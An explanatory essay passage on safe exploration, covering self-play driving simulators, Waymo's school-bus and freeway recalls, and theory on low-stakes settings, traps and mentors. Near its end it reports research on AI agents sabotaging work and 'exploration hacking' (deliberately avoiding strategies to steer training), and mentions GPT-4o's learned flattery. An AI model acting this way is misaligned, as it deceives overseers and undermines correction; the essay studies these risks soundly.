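Engineers can write rules for simulated road users, train them to imitate recordings, or have them learn through self-play, as in Go. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by a team at Apple (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), describes Gigaflow, a simulator that uses self-play with up to 150 road users on the same streets. The same neural network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, and learns from all of them at once.

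Each simulated world uses one of eight artificial maps, which the simulator stretches, shears and flips for variety. Road users start at random places and have to reach random destinations. They earn reward for getting there and for keeping to their lane, and lose it for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and sudden changes of speed or direction. The simulator weights these rewards differently for each road user, so some drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the road user it controls but not those of the others, so it has to learn to cope with other drivers without information about their intentions.

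Eight graphics processors ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. It cost less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total. On real roads, average American drivers would have killed about 12 people over that distance, and the simulated drivers started out far worse than average.

The researchers tested the policy at several stages on a road where an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. The training times in the table are worked out from the simulator's speed of 4.4 billion steps an hour.

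| Steps of driving | Training time | Behaviour at the obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 80 seconds | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | 14 minutes | Cars avoid collisions but can't merge across several lanes |
| 10 billion | 2.3 hours | Cars in the furthest lane sometimes merge |
| 100 billion | 23 hours | All cars get through |

Most driving is uneventful and teaches the network little, so the algorithm discarded up to 80% of the data and kept the moments when an action turned out much better or worse than expected.

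The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three outside benchmarks without training on any of them. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The researchers attributed nine to sensor noise or faulty starting positions, and two to other vehicles running red lights. In the other four, simulated pedestrians who couldn't react walked into the car while it was standing still or trying to avoid them. On Waymax, which uses Waymo's recordings, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. The researchers classified the collisions of their own policy, but they published videos of them.

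In a longer simulation, the policy drove over 3 million km between incidents. For reference, the researchers cite an average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. The comparison favors the policy because the researchers had reduced the simulator's noise and set every driver to put safety first. The policy therefore shared the road only with cautious copies of itself, and KataGo's losses show that such practice may reveal little about how a system will perform against other opponents.

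Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't claim that their policy could drive a real car. The policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) begins to close this gap by training policies through self-play on simulated camera images.

### The simulator gap

The simulator gap is the difference between how a simulator behaves and how the real world does. A policy trained for thousands of simulated years will have learned the simulator's errors as thoroughly as the parts that match the real world.

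In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. They trained two smaller networks in one simulator and tested them in another, CARLA, which models vehicles in more detail. On one set of CARLA routes the networks scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They were trained on far less driving than Gigaflow (57 and 630 simulated years), but the researchers traced many of the failures to differences between the simulators.

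In early experiments, the simulated cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds because nothing limited their tyres' grip, so the researchers added a limit. They also made each car's steering and acceleration up to 10% stronger or weaker than the policy's output, without giving the policy the size of the error. The policy had to correct its course as it went, instead of relying on one exact response. Without this variation, the networks steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

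The training simulator represented a red light as a red line across the lane entering a junction, and penalised a car for crossing it. One network learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive round the end of the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. More training in the same simulator would only have reinforced the manoeuvre. On a real street, the car would risk a head-on collision as well as running the light.

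People are probably harder to simulate than tyres or traffic lights. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. Copies of one policy can settle on conventions that work well among themselves, such as which car goes first at a narrow bridge, but a human driver who doesn't follow the convention may enter the bridge at the same time.

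### Waymo's critic and its check on each path

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and the company had simulated tens of billions more. It uses closed-loop simulation to train and test its driving software on events too rare or dangerous to stage on a road, such as a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway.

A second AI system, the Waymo Critic, reviews driving both on the road and in the simulator. It flags problems ranging from broken traffic laws to uncomfortable stops, and leaves the most complicated cases to engineers. Waymo says that without a good critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". The critic serves much the same purpose as a summariser's reward model and presumably has the same weakness, since it can flag only the kinds of bad driving it recognises.

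A separate validation layer on the car checks every path the driving software proposes and blocks any that would exceed physical limits, break traffic laws or risk a collision. Plus (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, uses a similar arrangement. Its policy, which also practises through self-play, proposes several paths, and a safety layer screens them before the lorry follows one.

Like the filter on a cooling plant, these layers can block only the dangers they recognise. A path into a closed lane looks legal if the car's software hasn't recognised that the lane is closed. According to Waymo's August account, newer models trained on both images and language help its cars interpret things like a police officer's hand signals. Three months later, the company recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars because they could fail to stay stopped for such signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues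 Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already corrected the fault in software when it filed the recall.

### What the miles prove

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, thinks simulated miles prove very little. In the Chinese interview *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), he dismisses an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He argues that the figure means nothing unless the company connects it to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and type of vehicle. Engineers also need a measure of coverage to show that their tests have included every kind of dangerous situation. Such measures exist for ordinary software, but nobody has yet produced one for self-driving cars.

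The objection is sound, though limited. If a simulator contains no school buses, ten billion miles in it provide no evidence about how a car will handle them. Sifakis counts about 15 basic driving manoeuvres, which engineers can test one at a time, but they also have to test combinations. With 15 manoeuvres, there are 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 possible sequences of three, even before varying the weather or other traffic. Sifakis has a stake in how the industry proves safety as an adviser to Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company planning its own robotaxi fleet, but this doesn't weaken the argument.

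Waymo's best evidence of safety is its record on real roads. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and it told The Independent that they have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians. Outsiders can examine such claims because Waymo publishes its mileage. The federal crash database doesn't include miles driven, and other companies don't publish theirs, so researchers can't calculate meaningful crash rates for those companies (Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, 2026).

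Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, doubts that even miles driven on real roads are enough to establish how safe the cars are. Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, and every change in where the cars drive, may invalidate earlier experience. Koopman also points out that human crash rates vary so much with circumstances that it is hard to know which rate to compare the cars with.

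The numbers support Koopman on deaths. One Waymo software release was in general use for about nine weeks in autumn 2025, when the fleet drove some two million miles a week. Average American drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths over those 18 million miles, so nine weeks without a death would be almost no evidence of how the release compared with a human driver. Showing with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe would take about 250 million miles without a death, or well over two years at that pace, and Waymo would have replaced the release many times by then.

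The company could reply that the combined record of many releases is evidence about how it develops and tests them, even if no single release drives far enough to show that it is safe. This argument is reasonable, and the crash figures are too good to dismiss. But an average over many releases and cities can hide a fault that appears in only one release or one kind of situation. Koopman adds, in a reply to a reader, that Waymo's results wouldn't apply to other companies even if they were correct.

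### Noticing change without exploring

A robotaxi learns a lot about other people without experimenting on them. Its software predicts what nearby drivers and pedestrians will do, and a few seconds later its sensors record what they did. If drivers in a new city speed up at amber lights, the predictions there will start to fail, and engineers can see this in the logs. But the car only observes how people respond to the way it already drives.

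Near misses give an earlier warning than crashes because they happen more often. Suppose one kind of crash happens once in ten million miles and the corresponding near miss happens 100 times as often. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would record about 20 near misses a week. If a change doubled the danger, the fleet would record about 40 the next week, far more than chance would explain. Even at the doubled rate, it would take about 100 weeks to record 40 crashes. The method assumes that engineers have correctly identified which events count as near misses.

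Developers can also run a new model in shadow mode, where it receives the same sensor data as the old model and calculates what it would do, but the old model keeps control. Engineers then study the moments when the two disagree. This exposes nobody to the new model's mistakes, but it has the same limitation as a replay. If the new model would have pulled out and the old one waited, the log records only what happened after waiting. To estimate what would have happened if the car had pulled out, engineers have to rebuild the moment in a closed-loop simulator and accept that the simulator differs from the real road.

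The next stage is to give the new model control of a few cars, then more. Waymo enters new cities in a similar way, with trials on closed courses followed by phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also restricts what the cars may do in each city. In November 2026 it allowed them on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company is exploring when it opens a new city, even though no car takes a random action. It works outwards from conditions it believes to be safe, much as SafeOpt does with a drone's settings.

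A company can retreat by the same steps. Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes on 11 occasions, without a collision or injury. Three of the cars drove into the same roadworks near San Francisco. Around the same time, another car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. California banned the company's cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways everywhere. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time that year that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state. Waymo is still working on the software, so its recall keeps the cars off freeways for now.

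Roadworks make monitoring hard because they change the road from one day to the next. Staying off freeways immediately removes the danger from roadworks there, but the fleet then collects no more evidence about how well it would handle them.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for school buses.

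Waymo explained the cause in its filing with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus, and moved the car on. The distributional shift came from Waymo's own update, which changed the predictions that one part of the software sent to another.

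The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first case Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, and the company found it by monitoring its cars on the road. That day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round the front of a stopped school bus and past its stop arm while children were getting off. A media report of that incident led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, given how far the fleet drove.

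Waymo's engineers noticed in October that such events were becoming more common, and traced the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo tested it and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the correction of the last car. By then the cars had received 12 citations for the fault, but had not hit anyone because of it.

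Twelve citations in seven weeks is about one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a new release could drive a million miles on the road and have a 43% chance of receiving none. Trying the release on 1% of the fleet first would have helped even less, since those cars would have needed more than a year, on average, to receive one citation. Staged releases are good at catching faults that appear every day, but for a fault this rare, developers need to think of school buses beforehand and deliberately test how the cars respond to them.

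In Austin, Texas, the violations continued after Waymo assured the school district in a letter of 5 November that the updates were in place. In a letter now in NHTSA's investigation file, the district complained of five more violations, including one in which a student was still in the road. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the correction, because installation continued until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused.

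Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, although every car already had the new software. Earlier that month, the district had lent it seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). By late January the district had counted 23 (Education Week, 2026).

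At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus, then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who helps when the software is uncertain. The question was whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Using a human assistant was a sensible fallback, but the answer was wrong. Five human drivers also passed the bus, but Waymo's cars are supposed to drive better than that.

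Pickford, an officer in the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". This is literally true of a frozen model, since a citation changes nothing in the car until engineers have found the cause, changed the software, tested it and installed it. But one successful correction reaches every car, not just one driver as a ticket does.

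It is still unclear whether this correction worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. On 6 November the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The inquiry is not a finding that the correction failed, and the regulator is keeping the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). If many of the later incidents resembled the one on 12 January, the correction may have worked but left a separate weakness in place.

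### What monitoring can't reveal

A fleet's logs contain no evidence about actions its cars never take. If the cars always wait for a very long gap in traffic before turning, engineers can't tell from the logs whether a shorter one would be just as safe.

Monitoring can also miss violations. Austin could document so many because its school buses carry cameras. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman suspects that these were a small part of the total, and that the same violations were happening wherever buses have no cameras. Waymo's cars have their own cameras, but a person or program still has to recognise a violation in the recording. On 12 January, the remote assistant's answer about the bus was recorded as fact. An automated review that trusted the answer would have classed the car's behaviour as correct, and software trained on that result would have learned that such a bus was safe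 to pass.

A fleet may also face dangers it hasn't met yet. If a type of accident has never happened in 200 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in 67 million miles, at 95% confidence. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars. If each drove as far as Waymo's cars did in 2025, the fleet would cover 13 to 20 million miles a week, and an accident at that rate would happen every three to five weeks. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in a fleet's size to turn more rare events into regular problems.

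## Which differences between the cases decide the matter

The seven cases differ in how bad a single mistake can be, whether anyone can undo it, who it harms, how soon someone corrects it, and how well a simulator can replace the real task.

| Case | Worst single mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears it | Time to notice and correct | Can a simulator replace the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
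| Games | A lost game | Yes, by starting again | Nobody | None needed | Yes, the game is the simulator |
| Summarisers in training | An offensive draft | Largely | Paid raters | Up to a night | Partly, with a reward model in place of readers |
| Assistants that learn from users | A deleted database, or advice that harms someone | Sometimes | Users and their customers | Five hours (Cursor) to five days (ChatGPT) | The computer yes, the user poorly |
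| News recommenders | A dull top story | No need | One reader | About 15 minutes | Partly, by reusing records of random choices |
| Robots and cooling plants | A broken machine or overheated servers | Usually, for money | Mostly the owner | Seconds to minutes | Roughly, since every machine differs |
| A car learning on the road | A death | No | Anyone nearby | About a second, with an alert driver | Partly |
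| Robotaxi fleets | A death | No | Passengers and bystanders | Eight weeks for the school-bus fault | Largely, but human reactions poorly |

A good simulator removes much of the need for live exploration but doesn't reduce the harm from a live mistake, so simulation has less bearing than it might seem on whether live exploration is acceptable. Robotaxi companies simulate billions of miles, but that practice doesn't make a random swerve on a real street any more acceptable.

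Fast correction helps only if it comes before the harm is complete. Even an alert safety driver can react too late when a learning car is passing a cyclist, and Cursor's five-hour cycle is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

The columns on whether a mistake can be undone and who bears the harm matter most. A robot's owner can choose to risk the robot and buy another if it breaks, but a pedestrian never agreed to the risk and can't be replaced. Liaw and Plaut (2026) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a self-driving car can't compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards.

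To judge some cases, we need to consider the size of a mistake and the speed of correction together. For example, one bad reply from a chatbot usually does little harm, but the chatbot can send millions of bad replies before anyone retrains the model.

### The low-stakes setting

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a setting low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over long periods matters. Those periods have to be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain.

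- ρ (rho) is the most that one decision can matter. Compare any two outputs the system could give at some moment, and assume that it behaves perfectly ever after. The difference in expected value between them is never more than ρ.
- k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up.
- T is the number of decisions it makes in all.

Assuming perfect behaviour afterwards makes ρ a measure of lasting harm. If a decision leads into a trap, even perfect behaviour can't get the system out, so the whole loss counts towards ρ.

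The target is a total value within the order of

ρ × k × √T

of what an aligned system would achieve, meaning one that does what its designers want. Per decision, the shortfall is ρk/√T, which falls as the system runs for longer.

Suppose that k is 1,000 and T is 100 million, and ignore constants. If ρ is 1, the total shortfall is 10 million, or 0.1 per decision. If ρ is a million, the shortfall is 100,000 per decision. Reducing that to 0.1 by running the system for longer would take a trillion times as many decisions, or about 3,000 years at a billion decisions a second. Faster retraining wouldn't be enough either, because even with k at 1, the system could lose 100 per decision.

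A system that meets the target can tolerate distributional shift. It may behave badly for a while when situations change, but it adapts as its developers keep retraining it on the new ones. Before retraining catches up, it can lose at most ρk, which is 1,000 per shift if ρ is 1 and k is 1,000. If one round of retraining were enough each time, 100 shifts would cause total losses of at most 100,000 over 100 million decisions, or 0.001 per decision. If ρ were a million and k stayed the same, a single shift could cause a loss of a billion.

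To argue that training can reach the target, Christiano first splits the total loss into separate decisions. Suppose an aligned system would achieve 100. The real system's first decision lowers the best total still possible to 98, its second loses nothing, and its third lowers the total to 97. The shortfall of 3 is the sum of the losses from each decision, judged in the situation the system was actually in. Developers therefore only have to train on the situations that arise, without anticipating tricky ones. For some kinds of model, the standard training method, gradient descent, provably keeps such a sum to the order of √T over T decisions, even if the situations keep changing.

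Developers can also lower ρ by changing where the system works. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The agent keeps training throughout, and a checking system examines the paper before anyone uses it. The agent could still sabotage the research, but Buhl, Pfau and colleagues argue that this would take many bad actions.

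Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and 0.1% of them, about 10, are bad. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions, a single run will very rarely contain enough. Three runs that could coordinate would have about 30 between them, which is why the reset matters. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works on the same principle, since it makes the worst single command much less harmful.

### Weak points in the low-stakes argument

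The √T result holds only for convex losses. A loss is convex if its plot against the model's weights forms a single bowl, so that small steps downhill lead to the bottom. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and nobody has proved a comparable result for it. Christiano replies that a network stuck in a poor valley would be a worse system whether or not it was aligned. The fair comparison is therefore with the best system that training could find, and Christiano knew of no experimental evidence against a √T bound measured that way. This argument is plausible, but it rests on experience rather than proof.

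The bound is also very loose. The news recommender at MSN made up to 1,000 decisions a second and learned from each about 15 minutes later, so k was about 900,000. The bound improves on losing ρ at every decision only when √T is larger than k, which would take 26 years at 1,000 decisions a second. But in a replay, a new policy overtook the human editors within about a minute's worth of decisions. The bound is right to include ρ and k, which do matter, but it is too loose to predict how well a system will do.

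A more serious problem is that the argument assumes a perfect training objective. Christiano grants that nobody can compute the true value of every decision, since some consequences take years to appear. Buhl and colleagues therefore suggest a bound with a second term:

ρk√T + ρε′T.

Here ε′ is the share of decisions the system still gets wrong when further training no longer helps. The second term grows in proportion to T, so running the system longer doesn't reduce it per decision. With ρ at 1, k at 1,000 and ε′ at 1%, it exceeds the first term after 10 billion decisions. From then on, the system loses at least 0.01 per decision however often its developers retrain it. The thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o flatter its users were a flaw of this kind, and retraining on them more often would only have produced the flattery sooner.

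Small harms can also add up without anyone noticing. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI system could still do great damage there, one small step at a time, if people didn't understand what it was doing. *Unexploitable search* describes a related danger in tasks that have many correct answers, such as coding and research advice. Suppose a coding assistant can choose among five suitable software libraries and always picks the one made by a particular company. Each choice is correct, so a reward for correct answers never discourages this preference, but after a million choices half an industry may depend on that company. The paper proposes a training game in which a system gains nothing by exploiting its freedom to choose among correct answers.

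Finally, ρ depends on what counts as a decision. A single ChatGPT reply matters little, but if the decision is whether to release a new version, ρ is large and T is small. GPT-4o had about five major updates in a year, which is too few for a guarantee about the average over many decisions to help.

### Agents that never stop exploring

Retraining can't repair a mistake that leads into a trap. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the issue by assuming that a system can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is recoverable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without that assumption.

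One possible requirement is that an agent eventually act optimally in every environment that a computer could simulate. This is weaker than the usual requirement of low regret, because the agent only has to end up doing as well as any agent could from its current position. An agent stuck in a pit meets the requirement if nothing it could do would help.

They prove that for any event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or reach a point after which it never again has a recognisable chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so limited that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried, which they call incapacitated. They compare this with mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a person the capacity for self-destruction.

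The proof relies on the agent having to try everything. A world could be identical to the real one until the agent presses a certain button for the tenth time, after which it receives the maximum reward forever. An agent that stops after nine presses can't rule this world out, so it would fail to act optimally there. The same is true of the eleventh press, the twelfth and every later one, so the agent has to keep pressing without end. If each press carries at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying it, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 presses and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

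The theorem assumes one thing about the real world, called No Heaven: the agent never gets permanently close to the maximum reward. If it did, it could stop looking for something better. A similar theorem covers agents that need to be optimal only on average over time, so relaxing the goal a little doesn't help.

One of the researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would turn into flight. It seemed unlikely, but only a jump could settle it, and never jumping might mean missing something wonderful every day. The sensible choice is not to jump and to leave the question open, and an agent that weighs probabilities can do the same. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take a sure reward of 0.5 or try an action that might give a reward of 1 from some unknown time onwards. Trying the action at the start is worthwhile because there is a 25% chance that it already gives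 the reward. After a failure at step 100, the chance that it will ever do so is only 1 in 103, and the agent does better never to try it again.

The theorem shows that optimality in every possible world, a familiar goal, is the wrong goal for dangerous settings. No deployed system aims for it, though, and we can't tell from a result about infinite time how soon disaster comes. The theorem also conflicts with the lesson from news recommenders, where a system that nearly stops exploring loses heavily when the world changes. A system that never stops exploring will eventually fall into a trap if there is one, so a developer who faces both changes and traps needs some other way to find out about changes.

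### Two untried actions

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell them apart in advance, so it can only guess, and half the time it gets the low reward forever. If the rewards differ by 1 per decision, the agent loses T/2 on average over T decisions, and a cleverer learning algorithm can't lower that figure.

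A system usually knows something about its actions, but it may not know what it needs to choose between them. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) studies planners that predict only the average result of each action. Suppose a robot has 100 steps to reach a goal, and can either cross directly in 20 steps or take a detour of 24. In one world the crossing is safe. In another it has a 10% chance of trapping the robot, which then uses up all 100 steps, so crossing takes 28 steps on average. The paper proves that two such worlds can look identical to a planner that works with averages. The planner must then make the same choice in both, so in one of them it takes four more steps on average than the better route would.

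A risk can also stay hidden because it is rare. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports simulations of a bandit in which the arm most likely to give a reward of 1 sometimes gives −1,000. If that arm gives 1 on 90% of tries and −1,000 on one try in 1,000, its average reward is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the agent would do better to avoid it. But on average an agent would try it about 1,000 times before the first disaster, and until then its average reward would be about 0.9.

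Agents that began with a badly mistaken belief that the world was mostly safe kept choosing this arm. Thompson sampling, a standard method of exploring in proportion to uncertainty, helped only slightly. A more cautious agent, which allowed for a risky world without assigning it an exact probability, did substantially worse than the ordinary agents when the world turned out to be fairly safe. No level of caution suits both worlds, so someone has to bring in outside knowledge.

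### Asking for help

A person who already knows which action is ruinous can tell the agent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They required the total chance of catastrophe to approach zero as the number of decisions, T, grows. This is much stricter than the usual standard, which only requires average regret per decision to fall toward zero. Regret of the order of √T would meet the usual standard while allowing 100 catastrophes in 10,000 decisions and 10,000 in 100 million.

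The first result is that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the right action in one gives no clue about the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough decisions the risk of catastrophe adds up to near certainty.

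The second result is positive. It assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a family simple enough to learn, and that an action the mentor recommended in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent mostly follows what it has learned, and asks the mentor whenever the current situation is too different from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. Its total extra risk and its rate of asking then both approach zero. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended this result to agents that must also earn a high reward, in a world that never resets.

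The number of questions grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. Over 100 million decisions, leaving out constants, an agent with n = 1 would ask about 1% of the time. With the seven quantities that describe the toy race car, it would ask 32% of the time. With the 240 distance measurements of the car on the Chinese campus, it would ask 96% of the time. Even 1% would be a lot for a car that makes ten decisions a second, because the mentor would get a question every ten seconds. The formula describes the worst case, and a real car could probably manage with fewer questions, but the theorem doesn't promise that.

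Cohen and colleagues proposed a similar agent, Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less often. The researchers say that having a person block dangerous actions, as in the Atari experiments, is better if the person can recognise which actions are dangerous. But they believe people also avoid many dangers by never doing anything complicated or strange enough to encounter them, and a person might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed such an action.

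All these results depend on the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. The driving cases show how hard this condition is to meet. Uber's safety driver in Tempe was watching a phone. The Waymo car in Austin stopped for the school bus and sent a question to a person, as the theory recommends, but the person gave the wrong answer.

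### Abstaining

A mentor may be unavailable or too slow, so Liaw and Plaut studied an agent that, in each situation, either follows an existing policy or abstains from acting. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

One method for learning when to abstain assumes that a policy works well in familiar situations and that its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. The agent draws a boundary around the familiar situations and always abstains outside it. Inside the boundary, it divides situations into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the results show that doing so is harmful.

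The boundary lies at a distance of ln T, the natural logarithm of the number of decisions. Suppose the policy earns 1 in the most familiar situation and at worst 1 less for each unit of distance. With a million decisions ahead, the boundary is at about 13.8, so a mistake inside it loses at most about 13. With 100 million decisions, the boundary moves out to 18.4. As in the two-action example at the start, an agent with more decisions left can risk a worse mistake in order to learn.

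The agent's average regret then approaches zero if situations keep coming from the same distribution. The agent needs the boundary because, if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first decision can have infinite expected regret. Even with the boundary, no agent can learn safely if every situation is far from the familiar ones, because abstaining gives no information about what would have happened. The best it can do is abstain forever, even if the policy would have worked perfectly.

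Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no mistake in their model is irreparable, since a long enough future can make up for any finite loss. That is a significant gap in a method meant to prevent deaths. The method also requires a safe way of doing nothing. A cooling plant can go back to its old control rules, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway or a surgical robot halfway through an operation can't safely do nothing. They would need a fallback policy that can bring the task to a safe end.

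### Accidents or better data?

Researchers disagree about what safe exploration means. After the release of Safety Gym, two AI alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, argued about it online. Shah said that in machine learning the term usually means that an agent makes no mistakes, even by accident. An example is training a self-driving car without a single collision.

Hubinger objected that "accident" has no clear meaning here. If an accident is any failure the engineer didn't intend, safe exploration would cover most of AI safety. If it is a failure to achieve the agent's own goal, preventing accidents just means making the agent more capable. If it is anything that earns a low reward, the problem becomes getting models to perform well in new situations. Hubinger preferred to define safe exploration as improving exploration across episodes, so that gathering data for later does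 less damage now.

Shah replied that he was reporting how the field used the term and wanted to avoid giving it a second meaning. He agreed that the usual definition doesn't suit very powerful systems, but thought it worked well for current ones, whose engineers can use their own knowledge to keep training safe. He also asked for a case that counts under one definition but not the other, and Hubinger didn't offer one. Another participant suggested that low regret covers both definitions. If catastrophes make up most of the possible regret, a system can keep its regret low only by avoiding them while still gathering useful data.

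For a robot or a car, the choice of definition makes little difference, since a method that prevents collisions during training satisfies both. Hubinger's definition is more useful for assistants that learn from users. When Composer learned to ask needless questions, it caused no accident, but the data it gathered was training it to do the wrong thing.

Hubinger's deeper concern was about agents that choose what to explore. Such an agent explores what serves its present goal. If that goal is wrong, exploration makes the agent better at pursuing it, and the agent has no reason to look for evidence of the mistake. Suppose it trains in small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and learns to look for the arrow. In a larger maze where the arrow and the exit are in different places, it will search the corridors efficiently for the arrow, but it won't try both to find out which one its designers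 meant.

Shah thought an agent that was uncertain about what its goal should be would explore that question, just as it would explore anything else important that it didn't know. Hubinger accepted this in principle but doubted that anyone knew how to give an agent the right uncertainty or check that the agent had it. They also disagreed about how far the concern applies to present systems. Shah pointed out that ordinary training rewards an agent only for what it achieves within an episode, so the agent has no incentive to explore for the benefit of later episodes.

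A capable agent might even deliberately avoid certain highly rewarded strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. Their safety argument relies on retraining to correct bad behaviour, and retraining can't reinforce a better strategy that the model never tries. They train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue and a judge decides which wins. One test they suggest is to freeze one debater and train the other against it for longer, much as researchers did with KataGo. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. But Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and they call this a major gap in their argument.
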